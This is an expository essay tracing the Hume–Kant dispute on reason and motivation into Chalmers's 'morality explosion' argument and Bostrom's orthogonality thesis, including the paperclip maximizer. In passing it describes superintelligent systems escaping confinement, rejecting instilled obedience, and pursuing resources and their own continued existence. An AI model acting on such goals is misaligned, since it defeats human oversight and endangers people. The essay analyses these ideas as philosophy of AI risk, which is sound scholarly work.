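# From Hume and Kant to the Orthogonality Thesis: How a Dispute about Reason Became a Claim about Possible Agents

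## Hume and Kant on reason, motivation and value

The orthogonality thesis is the claim that an agent could in principle have almost any level of intelligence together with almost any final goal, meaning a goal it pursues for its own sake. Nick Bostrom stated the thesis in 2012, while discussing what very intelligent machines might want. In 2010 David Chalmers had asked whether such machines would have better values than ours, and had treated the question as a dispute between David Hume and Immanuel Kant. Bostrom said that his thesis does not presuppose Hume's theory of motivation. In 2013 Stuart Armstrong defended a narrower version, arguing that agents with such combinations of intelligence and goals can exist and that people could build them.

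The older dispute is about whether reason can do more than show people how to get what they want. Hume, in his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), held that reason can move people only by serving the desires they have. Kant argued in 1785 that people can also use reason to work out what to aim at, and that reason can itself move them to pursue it.

### Hume's arguments

In *Of the influencing motives of the will*, a section of the *Treatise*, Hume attacks the old view that reason and passion conflict and that virtue consists in following reason. His "passions" include desires as well as emotions. He tries to prove that reason alone never produces an action and cannot oppose a passion.

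Hume divides reasoning into demonstration, as in mathematics, and reasoning about causes and effects, and argues that neither can motivate action by itself. A merchant adds up his accounts because he wants to know what sum will pay his debts, but the arithmetic does not make him want to pay them. Reasoning about causes likewise only directs an impulse that already exists. Someone who expects pain or pleasure from a thing feels averse or drawn to it, and then works out what would cause it. If the person cared about neither the cause nor the effect, learning that one produces the other would not move them. Hume concludes that reason cannot hold back a desire, because that takes an opposing impulse, which must come from another desire.

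Hume also argues that passions cannot conflict with reason because they do not represent anything. A belief represents the world and so can be false, but a man's anger no more represents something than his thirst or his height does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hume's Moral Philosophy* reports that interpreters still disagree about how this argument works and whether it is sound. An obvious objection is that people are usually angry at someone about something, so anger does seem to represent something. Hume does allow that a passion can rest on a mistake. A man may long for a fruit because he wrongly thinks it delicious, or try to get it in a way that will not work. But the mistake is then in his judgement, and the longing stops once he sees it.

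Hume thinks that a preference is not contrary to reason unless it involves a mistake of this kind. Notoriously, he says that someone who would let the whole world be destroyed to avoid a scratched finger is not going against reason. He adds that it is no more contrary to reason to prefer what one knows to be one's own lesser good, so he does not think that even prudence is a requirement of reason.

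Hume thought that human values come from a nature people largely share, and so are not arbitrary. He lists benevolence, love of life and kindness to children among the instincts that belong to human nature, and says that people mistake these desires for reason because they are calm. He also gave a large role to sympathy, the tendency to pick up other people's feelings. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he took human beings to be both selfish and humane, with a "limited generosity" that favours family and friends over strangers. A person who really did prefer the end of the world to a scratched finger would horrify nearly everyone, and Hume's point in the remark about the finger is only that this horror would not be a conclusion reached by reason.

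### From motivation to morality

Later in the *Treatise*, Hume applied the argument to morality. In *Moral Distinctions not deriv'd from Reason*, he observes that moral opinions affect conduct. People hold back from an act because they think it unjust, or go through with one because they think it their duty. He argues that reason alone has no such effect, so moral opinions do not come from reason alone. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *David Hume* calls this the "Influence Argument" and infers from it that purely rational beings without feelings, if there are any, could not understand the difference between virtue and vice.

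Such beings would lack a sentiment. Hume suggests that someone who examines a wilful murder from every side will find motives, volitions and thoughts, but no further fact that is the vice. They will find the vice only when they notice their own disapproval. In the next section of the book, *Moral distinctions deriv'd from a moral sense*, he concludes that morality is "more properly felt than judg'd of".

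Philosophers now call the view that anyone who sincerely judges an act morally required is necessarily moved, at least somewhat, to do it "motivational internalism". If internalism is true and belief alone never moves anyone, then a moral judgement cannot be just a belief, and Hume has a strong case. But he appeals only to the common experience that duty often governs people, which is weaker support. Moral realists, who hold that there are moral truths that do not depend on what anyone thinks, can accept that duty often governs people and explain it differently. They can say that most people want to do what is right, and that their moral beliefs steer that desire just as beliefs about fruit steer hunger. On this account, someone could discover a moral truth and not care about it.

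Hume saw this possibility and used it against his opponents. Even if reason did discover eternal standards of right and wrong, he says, it would still be "one thing to know virtue, and another to conform the will to it". Anyone who thinks the standards bind every rational mind must show that knowing them moves every well-disposed mind, however much those minds differ in other ways. Hume thinks nobody can show this, because we learn what causes what only from experience.

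This passage is as close as Hume comes to the modern question about possible minds, but it also limits his own claim about motivation. If only experience can show what moves a mind, then his finding that reason alone moves nobody applies only to the minds he had observed. It does not rule out a different sort of mind that belief alone could move. To rule that out, he would need his argument that passions represent nothing, which does not rest on observation but is the more contested of the two.

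### Three claims under one name

People who call themselves Humeans, or who call others that, may have any of these in mind:

1. Belief alone never moves anyone to act, because it always takes some desire as well. This is the Humean theory of motivation.
2. No final desire is contrary to reason.
3. Intelligence does not settle what one values.

These three claims are about different things. The Humean theory of motivation is about what produces action. The claim that no final desire is contrary to reason is about which faults count as faults of reason. The claim about intelligence concerns which traits can occur together in one mind. Hume argues at length for the first two. He never quite states the third, though it is natural to draw it from his work.

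Suppose that a tax accountant has fallen out with his neighbour over a hedge. He wants the man ruined. He stands to gain nothing by it, and he goes about it with great skill, through planning objections and well-timed letters to the council. (Hume knew the type: resentment, he says, makes people desire an enemy's punishment quite apart from any advantage to themselves.)

The accountant's sister thinks that the grudge drives him, and that his knowledge of planning law would not move him to act without it. She accepts the Humean theory of motivation. But she also thinks it is unreasonable to want a man's ruin for its own sake over a hedge, even if one has all the facts about the hedge right. So she denies that final desires are beyond rational criticism.

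His wife disagrees with her. She finds the wish nasty but not irrational, though she is sure that a really intelligent man would grow out of it. She accepts that no final desire is contrary to reason, but thinks that intelligence limits what a person will value.

A friend believes that the thought "I owe him an apology" could, without any desire, make the accountant go next door to apologize. The friend therefore rejects the Humean theory of motivation. But the friend doesn't expect intelligence to produce that thought, and so agrees with Hume's followers about intelligence.

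Each of these people holds a consistent position, though it may be wrong. Readers most often overlook the wife's position. Even if a desire breaks no rule of reason, minds above a certain level of ability might not go on having it. Perhaps whatever makes a mind very intelligent also changes what it wants. That would be a fact about how minds work, and it would neither follow from Hume's arguments about reason nor contradict them.

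The sister's position shows that the word "rational" is ambiguous. Instrumental rationality is skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to whatever goals one has. Thick rationality also requires reasonable goals. The accountant has plenty of instrumental rationality. His sister thinks he falls short of thick rationality, while a strict Humean thinks there is no such further standard. Instrumental skill can even serve aims that the agent disowns. Wallace (2001) gives the example of the extraordinary talent many people show for putting off tasks they regard as worthwhile, and suggests calling it "cleverness".

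### Kant's claim that pure reason can be practical

Kant also warns, at the start of the first section of *Groundwork for the Metaphysics of Morals*, that understanding, wit and judgement can become extremely evil in the service of a will that is not good. He adds that a villain's cold-bloodedness makes the villain both more dangerous and more abominable. The existence of clever scoundrels is therefore consistent with Kant's view. He disagrees with Hume about whether reason is anything more than cleverness.

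Kant argues that if the command not to lie is a moral law, it must hold for every rational being, not only for human beings. It therefore cannot rest on feelings that humans happen to share, as Hume thought morality did, because other rational beings might lack them. Kant thinks a rule based on such feelings may be useful advice, but is not a moral law.

Kant says that everything in nature works according to laws, but only a rational being can act on its *idea* of a law, that is, on a principle. He calls this capacity the will and identifies it with practical reason. A being governed completely by reason would always do what is right, so "ought" would not apply to it. Human beings have inclinations that often conflict with reason, so they experience its principles as commands, which Kant calls imperatives.

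Most imperatives are hypothetical, which means they tell people what to do given some aim. A physician's instructions for curing a patient and a poisoner's instructions for killing one are equally good as instructions if they both work. Anyone can escape a hypothetical imperative by giving up the aim. A categorical imperative commands an action as necessary in itself, whatever a person's aims, so no one can escape it this way. Kant thinks morality, if it exists, consists of categorical imperatives.

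Kant then argues that the content of such a command follows from the idea of it alone. Because the command cannot depend on any particular aim, it can require only that a person's maxim, the principle on which they act, be fit to serve as a law for everyone. He concludes that one should act only on a maxim that one could at the same time will to be a universal law.

Kant's best-known example is a man who needs money and knows that he cannot repay a loan, but also knows that nobody will lend to him unless he promises to. His maxim would be to borrow when short of money and promise repayment, knowing that it will never come. If everyone in need acted on that maxim, nobody would believe such promises, and the man would gain nothing by making one. His plan works only as long as other people do not follow his principle, so he cannot will it as a law for all. The test does not depend on sympathy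 for the lender or on the risk that the man will lose his credit.

The claim that pure reason can be practical has two parts. The first is that reason by itself can arrive at a principle like this one, without taking an aim from desire. The second is that grasping the principle can move a person to act on it, without any prior desire. Kant admits that no example could prove the second claim, because a hidden fear of disgrace may always lie behind even the most upright act.

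What he offers instead, in the last section of the book, is an argument from freedom. Rational beings cannot act except under the idea that they are free. A free will is not a lawless one, so it must follow a law that it gives itself, and that law turns out to be the categorical imperative. "Ought" is then the name for what a rational being would do if nothing got in the way of its reason. As to how reason manages to move anyone, Kant says that no human being can explain it and that it is a waste of effort to try. (Whether all this makes him a moral realist depends on how one reads the definition. His moral law does not wait on anyone's opinion, but it has its source in rational willing and not in facts outside it.)

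### Korsgaard on what reasons can do

Christine Korsgaard (1986), in *Skepticism about Practical Reason*, identified two ways of doubting Kant's claim and showed why the distinction between them is important. Content scepticism, as she calls it, is doubt about whether principles of reason can give any real guidance on what to choose. A content sceptic might, for example, suspect that the universal-law test rules nothing out. Motivational scepticism is doubt about how far reason can serve as a motive. Russell, in *Practical Reason and Motivational Scepticism*, finds both doubts already present in Hume's remark about knowing virtue and conforming the will to it.

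Korsgaard's thesis is that motivational scepticism has no force of its own. She grants the sceptic that a reason for action has to be able to move people. But the requirement, properly stated, is that reasons "must be capable of motivating rational persons", and people are not always rational. Rage, grief or illness can get in the way. So the fact that a consideration leaves someone cold does not show that it is no reason for that person. To show that, the sceptic would have to argue that reason never required the act in the first place, which is content skepticism again. (Her requirement is not the same as motivational internalism, which says that sincere moral judgement always moves the person who makes it, rational or not.)

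Korsgaard makes the same point about ordinary means and ends. A being might work out correctly how to get what it wants and still not be moved to do it. She calls this "true irrationality", since the failure is not in the being's causal reasoning. Hume cannot allow for such a case. He would have to say that the being did not really want the end, or that it wanted something else more.

*The Humean Theory of Practical Irrationality* replies on behalf of Hume's followers that people act according to how strongly their desires motivate them at the moment, while what it is rational to do depends on how strong those desires are as standing dispositions. On this view, a craving that is vivid now can override a desire that is stronger in the long run. This seems a fair answer for the procrastinator, but it is less clear that it covers Korsgaard's imaginary being, which has no competing craving to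 explain its behavior.

Korsgaard's argument also changes what a Kantian has to predict. If reasons move people only in so far as they are rational, a Kantian can expect a *fully* rational agent to act morally without expecting anything in particular of a clever one. The accountant with his hedge is no counterexample, because he is good at planning but not, on this view, fully rational. A Kantian can reject the other two Humean claims and still agree that intelligence does not settle what one values, as long as "intelligence" means instrumental rationality. This makes the Kantian position hard to refute with examples of intelligent people who act immorally, but it also means that the position gives little support to the hope that greater intelligence would make people moral. That hope depends on the further claim that instrumental and thick rationality tend to grow together, and Korsgaard's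 argument gives no evidence for or against it.

Russell thinks that Korsgaard has avoided the sceptic's question of how a reason can move someone to act. Korsgaard can say what blocks a reason from moving someone, such as grief or rage, but when a reason succeeds she says only that the person was rational. She defends this by comparing action with belief, since nobody asks for a special mechanism to explain why a rational person accepts the conclusion of a sound argument. Russell answers that action is different because it sets a body in motion, and the sceptic wants to know what causes that motion. Explaining why a reason failed to move someone does not explain how reasons move anyone, just as damp may explain why a flame failed to light something without explaining how flames light anything.

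Bernard Williams argued that a reason can move a person only by drawing on motives that person already has. Korsgaard accepts this, and suggests that the capacity to respond to pure practical reason may be among the motives every rational being has. Russell objects that this names the capacity without explaining it, and he seems right. It is less clear that Hume's followers can explain motivation much better. They can say that it comes from desires, but on Hume's own account of causes, we know only from experience that desires motivate us at all.

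Later Humeans have defended the theory of motivation on other grounds, and Russell's objection helps them because it does not resolve the doubt about whether reason can motivate. The objection does not affect what Korsgaard showed about clever agents, which requires only that an agent can be good at finding means without being fully rational. A Kantian can maintain this without knowing how reason motivates anyone.

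## Chalmers's question: would more intelligent machines have better values?

Kant wrote about rational beings in general, but he and Hume had only people to observe. Chalmers (2010) applied their dispute to machines in *The Singularity*, where he asked what people could do before an "intelligence explosion" to make it turn out well. He thought people should take this idea very seriously. It came from the statistician I. J. Good, who argued in 1965 that a machine better than any human at designing machines could design an even better one, which could do the same, until machines far surpassed human intelligence.

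### Where Hume and Kant come in

One precaution is to confine the machines, for example to a virtual world. Chalmers thought this might work for a while with early systems, but that a superintelligence that wanted to escape almost certainly would. By superintelligence he meant a system at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. Safety therefore depends heavily on what such systems want. Chalmers used "values" broadly, to mean goals, desires and preferences, and admitted that it might be anthropomorphic to expect very alien systems to have any.

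The values of the first systems also matter because later systems may inherit them. If people build machines that value scientific progress, those machines will naturally build successors that value it too. Programmers might write the values in directly, as a utility function, which is a rule that scores outcomes. If the machines instead come out of learning or artificial evolution, people can influence their values only indirectly, through what they reward or select. Something can go wrong at any generation. For example, a machine in an emergency might have to build a powerful successor at once, with no time to get the successor's values right. Chalmers would not expect humans to survive in the long run if a powerful system valued science and was merely neutral about human existence.

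Chalmers then admits that he has so far largely assumed that intelligence and values are independent, so that designers can add whatever values they like. He introduces Hume and Kant here, in a discussion of five short paragraphs and a footnote. On the Humean view of value, as he describes it, a system might be "as intelligent and as rational as one likes" and still have any values whatever, whereas on the Kantian view some values are more rational than others.

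### The argument for a morality explosion

Chalmers does not claim that Kant was right. He asks what would follow if he was. In numbered steps, the argument is:

1. Rationality constrains values.
2. Intelligence is sufficiently correlated with rationality.
3. So intelligence constrains values.
4. A fully rational system would also be fully moral.
5. So an intelligence explosion would bring a "morality explosion" along with it.

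The first three steps use only the general Kantian view. The fourth is Kant's own, stronger doctrine.

Chalmers draws a bad and a good consequence from step 3. A sufficiently intelligent system might reject its predecessors' values because it finds them irrational, which would make later systems harder to constrain. People might instil obedience in the first generation, but the tenth might reconsider it and reject it. However, the new values might be better. If step 4 is also true, the systems at the end of the process would be supermoral as well as superintelligent, so Chalmers says we can presumably expect them to be benign.

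That "presumably" marks a gap in the argument. Earlier in the paper, Chalmers separates what is good for us and those we care about from what is good from a neutral standpoint. He says that replacing humans wholesale with other systems would plausibly be bad in the first sense, but that there is a case for calling it good in the second, at least if the value of a life depends on its intelligence and complexity. A supermoral machine might find that case convincing. A Kantian can reply that Kant forbade treating any rational being merely as a means, which would protect people. But that reassurance depends on the content of Kant's morality, which the five steps do not establish.

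Chalmers lists several ways to resist the argument. The simplest is to reject the Kantian claims, which removes steps 1 and 4. One can also hold that a system can be intelligent without being rational, so that step 2 is false. Or one can suspect that Kant's "rationality" is a special kind that already includes morality, in which case there is no particular reason to expect intelligent systems to have it.

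The suspicion that "rationality" is ambiguous seems to deserve the most attention, because it affects both step 1 and step 2. If the word means instrumental rationality, step 2 is easy to believe, since skill at choosing means is much of what people call intelligence, but it is hard to see why that skill should constrain anyone's ends, as step 1 requires. If it means thick rationality, step 1 is true almost by definition, but step 2 becomes the bold claim that systems good at solving problems also tend to have reasonable goals. A Kantian could defend that claim by arguing that a system able to ask whether its beliefs are justified could also ask whether its aims are worth having. A Humean would ask what standard the system could use to judge an aim, other than its remaining aims.

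Someone might also accept step 3 and still reject the morality explosion. Chalmers points out that intelligence and values could be related without more intelligent systems being more moral. Perhaps all very intelligent systems come to care about mathematics, or become impatient with slower thinkers, without their values becoming morally better.

The argument faces a further difficulty that Chalmers does not list. He introduces step 4 as the claim that rationality *correlates* with morality, but he then states a claim about a *fully* rational system. Kant could be right about that system even if the correlation failed among less rational ones. A bright fourteen-year-old, for example, may see through the rules he grew up with before he can see the point of them, and behave worse for a few years as a result. Any machine that people build will presumably fall short of full rationality too, so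 the argument needs a premise about partly rational systems, which Kant's doctrine does not provide.

Chalmers says he sympathizes more with Hume but cannot be certain. If there is a fair chance that Kant was right, anyone planning to control machines by fixing their values has to allow for it. Chalmers concludes that this old philosophical debate may have enormous practical consequences.

### How strong a correlation would be enough?

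Chalmers does not say how much correlation is "sufficient". Nobody has scored a large population of systems for intelligence, rationality and morality, so the figures below are hypothetical and test only the form of the argument. A correlation of 1 means that two scores rise together in a straight line, 0 means that they have no straight-line relation, and −1 means that one falls in a straight line as the other rises.

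It is tempting to think that if intelligence goes with rationality, and rationality goes with morality, then intelligence must go with morality. Safer and Watson (2008), in *Using Correlation in Studies of Studies*, point out that this does not follow: two positive correlations do not guarantee a positive third. If intelligence and rationality correlate at *a*, and rationality and morality at *b*, the correlation between intelligence and morality can be as low as

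ab − √((1 − a²)(1 − b²)).

The essay *When is correlation transitive* gives a short proof. Put all three scores on a scale with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Then split intelligence (I) into a part that goes with rationality (R) and a remainder (U) that is uncorrelated with it, and split morality (M) in the same way, with remainder V:

I = aR + √(1 − a²) U

M = bR + √(1 − b²) V

Multiplying the two lines and averaging over the population gives a correlation between I and M of ab + √((1 − a²)(1 − b²)) × *c*, where *c* is the correlation between the two remainders. Since *c* can be anything from −1 to 1, the correlation between I and M is lowest when *c* is −1.

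If both known correlations are 0.6, the minimum is 0.36 − 0.64 = −0.28, so the more intelligent systems in such a population could tend to be *less* moral, even though both links in the chain are fairly strong. If both are 0.8, the minimum is 0.64 − 0.36 = 0.28. The last column of this table gives the result, ab, when the remainders are unrelated.

| Both known correlations | Lowest possible correlation of intelligence with morality | Correlation if the remainders are unrelated |
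|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.50 | 0.25 |
| 0.6 | −0.28 | 0.36 |
| 0.7 | −0.02 | 0.49 |
| 0.8 | +0.28 | 0.64 |
| 0.9 | +0.62 | 0.81 |

If the two correlations are equal, each must exceed about 0.71 to guarantee that the third is positive. A strong correlation can't always make up for a weak one. If the two are 0.9 and 0.4, the third can be as low as about −0.04.

The minimum is a worst case. It occurs only if the part of intelligence that isn't rationality works directly against the part of morality that isn't rationality, as might happen if the first were pure cunning and the second pure candour. Someone who knew only the two correlations should expect the third to be about *ab*, as *When is correlation transitive* also shows. A Kantian could argue for the same figure on the ground that intelligence affects morality only through rationality. An opponent will answer that intelligence also helps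 people find excuses and get away with things. The phrase "sufficiently correlated" leaves this disagreement unstated, and a larger *a* does not settle it unless *a* is very high.

A small positive correlation would still matter a great deal if it held at every level of intelligence. If the correlation were 0.28 and the relation linear, systems ten standard deviations above average in intelligence would on average be 2.8 standard deviations above average in morality. But a correlation measured in one population may not hold in another, and no one has measured this one in superintelligent machines. Chalmers makes much the same point earlier in his paper, warning that a measure of intelligence may correlate with various abilities in humans but not in artificial systems. He also suspects that it might correlate well with a capacity to calculate and less well with a capacity for wisdom.

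Earlier in the paper, he defines a relation that would support a morality explosion better than correlation does. Within a class of systems, one quantity "loosely tracks" another if, for every level of the second, some level of the first guarantees it. Loose tracking is transitive. If enough intelligence guarantees any degree of rationality, and enough rationality guarantees any degree of morality, then enough intelligence guarantees any degree of morality. The inference to a morality explosion is therefore valid if loose tracking replaces correlation.

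The premises are then much harder to believe, because a guarantee has no exceptions. One intelligent agent with bad values would not refute them, since bad values might be impossible above some higher level of intelligence. But if agents with bad values are possible at every level, values do not track intelligence as the premises require.

Chalmers notes that an intelligence explosion needs the right relations to hold in only one type of system. For people to be safe, however, morality would have to track intelligence in every type of system that became powerful. It might do so in emulated human brains, which would begin with roughly human values, but not in programs evolved to win at trading.

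He also observes that better designers may be better at creating systems with a given trait, even if they are no more likely to have that trait themselves. Very able designers need not be happy, for example, but they may be better at making happy systems. The same could be true of morality. A superintelligence might know how to build a moral successor, but whether it did so would depend on its own values, which the argument was meant to predict.

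### Which Humean claim Chalmers has in mind

Chalmers's description of Hume combines the second and third of the three Humean claims, that no final desire is contrary to reason and that intelligence does not settle what one values. It leaves out the first, the Humean theory of motivation. Chalmers compares a system's values with its rationality and does not discuss what makes the system act.

The accountant's sister accepts the Humean theory of motivation but rejects the Humean view of value, while his friend rejects the theory of motivation but could still fully accept the view of value. So settling whether beliefs can motivate would not by itself settle whether the view that Chalmers attributes to Hume is true.

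The accountant's wife does not think his grudge is irrational, but she expects intelligence to cure it. Her view fits neither of Chalmers's descriptions. If something like it is true of machines, Chalmers's problem of control arises even without Kant's view of reason. Later systems would lose the values people gave them because of how intelligent minds work, and we would have no Kantian reason to expect the new values to be better.

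In footnote 20 of his paper, Chalmers turns from what is rational to how minds are built, which bears on her view. He says there are certainly Humean cognitive architectures, in which values are independent of reasoning both about what is the case and about how to achieve things. A route planner is a simple example. It finds the fastest, cheapest or prettiest road, depending on what its user asks for, but searches the map in the same way each time. Chalmers notes that discussions of value in AI tend to assume this kind of design.

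Chalmers grants that such designs are possible, "at least in limited systems", but he does not think it obvious that all AIs will have one, that human beings do, or that such a design would be an effective way to reach AI. The last doubt is the most interesting, because the Humean could be right about what is possible and still be wrong about what people will build. Perhaps engineers could in principle give a superb reasoner any goal, but the only practical way to get such a reasoner is a long training that also shapes what it wants. The route planner does not help decide this, because nobody had to give it wants of its own to make it good at maps. The doubt does not support Kant in particular, however, because values that develop together with reasoning need not be reasonable.

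Chalmers also relies on a working assumption that these machines are like persons, at least in that they think, reason and make decisions. A post on Oxford University Press's blog (2015) argues that even if rationality did lead rational agents to the same values, it would do so only for agents with conscious goals and plans, and a machine could be extremely good at manipulating its surroundings without being such an agent. The post also mentions a popular view of rationality on which agents should be unwilling to change their desires, since an agent whose desires change will stop pursuing its present goals. On that view, Chalmers's imagined system makes a mistake when it throws out its predecessors' values, whereas a Kantian would say that it is correcting a mistake in those values.

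### The commentaries of 2012

In 2012 the *Journal of Consciousness Studies* published commentaries on Chalmers's paper. In the *Introduction*, Awret (2012) described the Humean approach as building values into a machine, for example as a fixed utility function, and the Kantian approach as allowing the machine to revise its values rationally. Awret found Kantian elements in two of the commentators. One was Jürgen Schmidhuber, who had designed "Gödel machines", programs that improve themselves by rewriting their own code. Awret counted these machines as Kantian because they can also rewrite their values, even if they decide at some stage to rid the planet of sentient biological life. This is far from Kant's own view, because a machine might revise its values only because its existing values recommend the change, and Hume had no objection to such instrumental reasoning.

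The physicist Frank Tipler comes closer to Kant. In *Inevitable Existence and Inevitable Goodness of the Singularity* (2012), he claimed that an ethical system is built into science and rationality, and that it would prevent AIs from destroying humanity even if they wished to. According to Awret, part of his reasoning is that good science requires honesty. That is plausible, but honesty is only a small part of morality, since a researcher can report every result truthfully and still not care what happens to other people.

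In *The Singularity: A Reply*, Chalmers answered his commentators without mentioning Hume or Kant. He discussed Tipler's physics but not the claim about ethics, and the only question he raised about Schmidhuber's machines was whether anyone could build them soon. He discussed values in the section on negotiating the singularity, in response to the economist Robin Hanson, who had compared conflict between humans and machines to conflict between generations and proposed managing it with laws and contracts. Chalmers replied that humans might have too little to offer such powerful machines, and that the machines might have little reason to respect human law. Both points depend on what the machines value, so he thought it crucial to ensure that their values fall within an appropriate range. He was again treating values as something for designers to get right, as he had in his 2010 paper before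 bringing in Kant.

Elsewhere in the reply, Chalmers responds to a suggestion by the AI researcher Murray Shanahan that superintelligent beings might outgrow our attitude to philosophical problems. Chalmers noticed that these beings appeared to hold the Wittgensteinian and Buddhist views that Shanahan himself found most attractive, and joked that by the same reasoning they would certainly be dualists about consciousness, as Chalmers is. He thought it more likely that they would have insights nobody has anticipated. He was talking about philosophy in general, but the objection applies equally to people who expect a superintelligence to confirm their own moral views.

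## Bostrom's thesis: which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible

Chalmers thought that intelligence might constrain what machines value, at least if Kant was right. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, argued that we cannot take this for granted. He starts by warning against judging all minds by human ones. The philosopher Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill seem very different to us, but their brains are nearly identical, and their minds are very similar compared with the full range of possible minds. Even an intelligent alien would presumably have evolved, so it would not be very surprising if it cared about food, injury or its offspring, whereas an artificial mind need not care about any of these.

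Bostrom then states the orthogonality thesis as follows: "Intelligence and final goals are orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely ..." He restates this as the claim that one could "in principle" combine "more or less any level of intelligence" with "more or less any final goal". By "intelligence" he means something like instrumental rationality, not thick rationality.

### The graph and the paperclip maximizer

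Bostrom pictures a graph with intelligence on one axis and final goals on the other. Each point stands for a logically possible artificial agent with that much intelligence and that goal. One such agent's only final goal is to count the grains of sand on Boracay, an island in the Philippines. Another's is to make as many paperclips as possible in its future lightcone, the part of space and time it could ever affect.

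Bostrom thinks such agents could be extremely intelligent because a search for good plans can serve any goal. The paperclip maximizer predicts how many paperclips each plan would produce and picks the plan with the most. The sand counter would search the same way, except that it would score plans by how complete and accurate they would make its count. Both would need to know about physics and about people who might get in the way, and both would gain from better methods of prediction.

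Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis*, an encyclopedia entry that the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky edited with others, supports this with a story. Suppose that aliens credibly offered us a million dollars for every paperclip we made. We could work out how to make a great many with no special difficulty, so an agent that wanted paperclips for their own sake could reason just as well. The story shows that intelligence can serve the making of paperclips. A Kantian would question whether a very intelligent mind could have paperclips as its *final* goal, and the story doesn't show this, because the people in it want the money.

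The paperclip maximizer first appeared nine years earlier in Bostrom's *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003), which describes a machine that turns first the Earth and then more and more of space into paperclip factories. *Paperclip maximizer* (2022) explains that the example was chosen because nobody is likely to build such a machine and because paperclips, unlike winning wars or curing cancer, stir little emotion.

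To conclude that this machine would be dangerous, Bostrom needs both the orthogonality thesis and his "instrumental convergence thesis", which holds that agents with very different final goals will tend to pursue some of the same means, such as gathering resources and staying in existence. Even a modest goal may not prevent this. A machine that wanted exactly 32 paperclips could make them and then use ever more resources to check that there were 32, as long as it didn't have to give up anything it cared about to do so.

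### What the wording commits Bostrom to

"Orthogonal" means at right angles. On a graph with orthogonal axes, a point can move along one axis without changing its position on the other. Intelligence fits on an axis fairly well, because we can at least roughly rank agents by it, but goals fit badly. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, an online essay, points out that motivations have no natural order, so it is unclear what the second axis would measure. For example, nobody can say whether counting sand lies further along it than making paperclips.

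Bostrom's thesis can be stated equally well using a table with a row for each level of intelligence and a column for each final goal, in any order. The thesis is then that nearly every cell contains a possible agent. The table would not show how many agents of each kind people will build.

The thesis claims only that certain agents are possible, so one workable design is enough for each combination of intelligence and goals. Arbital gives the example of AIXI-tl, a theoretical design for an agent that can care only about its own sensory data, such as a reward signal. It would be hard to make this design care about the amount of diamond in the world, but that is no objection to the thesis if another design could care about it. Chalmers's doubt about whether all AIs will have a Humean architecture is no objection either. His remark that such architectures are possible "at least in limited systems"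 is closer to an objection, because the thesis requires them, or something that works as well, to be possible in the most intelligent systems too.

Each point on Bostrom's graph represents a different agent, and the points don't move. "Freely vary" is probably the most misleading phrase in the thesis, because it suggests a single agent becoming more intelligent while its goal stays fixed. In *General purpose intelligence*, Armstrong declined to defend free variation in any "dynamical" sense, which he thought could be hard to define, and took the thesis to be about which states are possible.

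"More or less" leaves room for exceptions, and Bostrom mentions a few. A very unintelligent system might be unable to have very complex goals, because they would not fit in its memory. To have a goal, rather than just store a description of it, a system may also need to connect the goal to the way it makes decisions, which takes processing power and perhaps intelligence. And a mind that can modify itself and urgently wants to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

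Arbital adds some stranger cases. No agent could make the number of apples on a table both even and odd at once. Goals can also refer to the agent's own reasons, such as making paperclips for some final reason *other* than valuing paperclips, and the entry does not claim that the thesis covers such goals.

Bostrom calls his constraints weak, but *How Weak Is the Orthogonality Thesis?* (2014), a blog post, objects that they are strong enough to defeat the thesis, because they rule out indefinitely large ranges of goals. The objection has some merit. A memory of *n* bits has only 2ⁿ possible states, so it can hold at most that many different goals. Since goals can be arbitrarily long and complicated, almost all of them are too large for any given mind to hold.

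But Bostrom's thesis requires only that each goal one could write down could be held by some sufficiently large mind, not that one mind could have any goal. Very intelligent minds can have very large memories, so the limit on memory rules out combinations mainly in the bottom rows of the table, where intelligence is low. It has much less effect on the top rows, which are the rows that matter to people worried about superintelligence.

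The mind that wants to be stupid is a different sort of exception. Nothing in Bostrom's description rules out a highly intelligent mind with this wish, but such a mind will probably act on it and make itself less intelligent, so the combination is unlikely to last.

### In principle and in practice

Bostrom explains "in principle" in note 4 of the paper. The thesis implies that most combinations of intelligence and goal are logically possible, but not that engineers would find it easy to give a superintelligence a goal of their choice, whether arbitrary or respectful of human beings, even if they already knew how to produce the intelligence.

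Bostrom also writes that it would be easier to build an AI with a simple goal, such as calculating digits of pi, than one with human-like values. The orthogonality thesis does not support this engineering claim, which needs a separate argument, perhaps that human values are much harder to specify.

Logical possibility is also a very weak kind of possibility. A kettle that boils water without using any energy is logically possible, because its description contains no contradiction, but the laws of physics rule it out. The accountant's wife believes that the way minds work prevents grudges like her husband's from surviving great intelligence. She can accept that a genius with such a grudge is logically possible, just as a physicist can accept that the kettle is. To contradict her, the thesis has to mean that the laws of nature allow such agents.

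Bostrom seems to intend this stronger claim too. He concludes that it is "no less possible" to build a superintelligence that cares only about the digits of pi than one that values human welfare. A reader could accept that such a machine involves no contradiction and still doubt that anyone could build it.

### Possibility, independence and stability

People often take the thesis to mean that intelligence and goals are statistically independent, so that learning how intelligent an agent is would tell us nothing about what it wants. This is a claim about a population of agents, and it does not follow from the claim that nearly every combination is possible. Suppose that engineers build 1,000 machines, half of them highly intelligent, with these goals:

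| | Goals that include human welfare | Other goals |
|---|---|---|
| Highly intelligent | 495 | 5 |
| Less intelligent | 250 | 250 |

Every cell has machines in it, so all four combinations are possible. But intelligence and goals are not independent, because 99% of the highly intelligent machines care about human welfare, compared with 50% of the others. Independence also does not imply that all combinations are possible. If all 1,000 machines wanted only to fold laundry, learning a machine's intelligence would add nothing to what we already knew about its goals. But we still wouldn't know whether a machine could want something else.

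This mistake is easy to make because statisticians often use "orthogonal" to mean "uncorrelated". Armstrong comes close to the statistical meaning at the start of *Orthogonality Analysis and Metaethics*. Before turning to Bostrom's thesis, he observes that some scientists have done evil things while many others have been quite conventional, and suggests that intelligence and ethics seem to vary "independently of each other, to some extent".

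*A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* includes two small polls on what the thesis implies. In the first, 14 of 16 people answered that intelligence and goals have no relationship or only an extremely weak one. In a reworded version, 10 of 13 chose answers about theoretical possibility. The polls are too small to show how often people misread the thesis as a statistical claim. Some people in the first poll may also have taken "no relationship" to mean only that neither logically implies the other. In the reworded poll, an early comment called the statistical answer clearly false, which may have discouraged people from choosing it.

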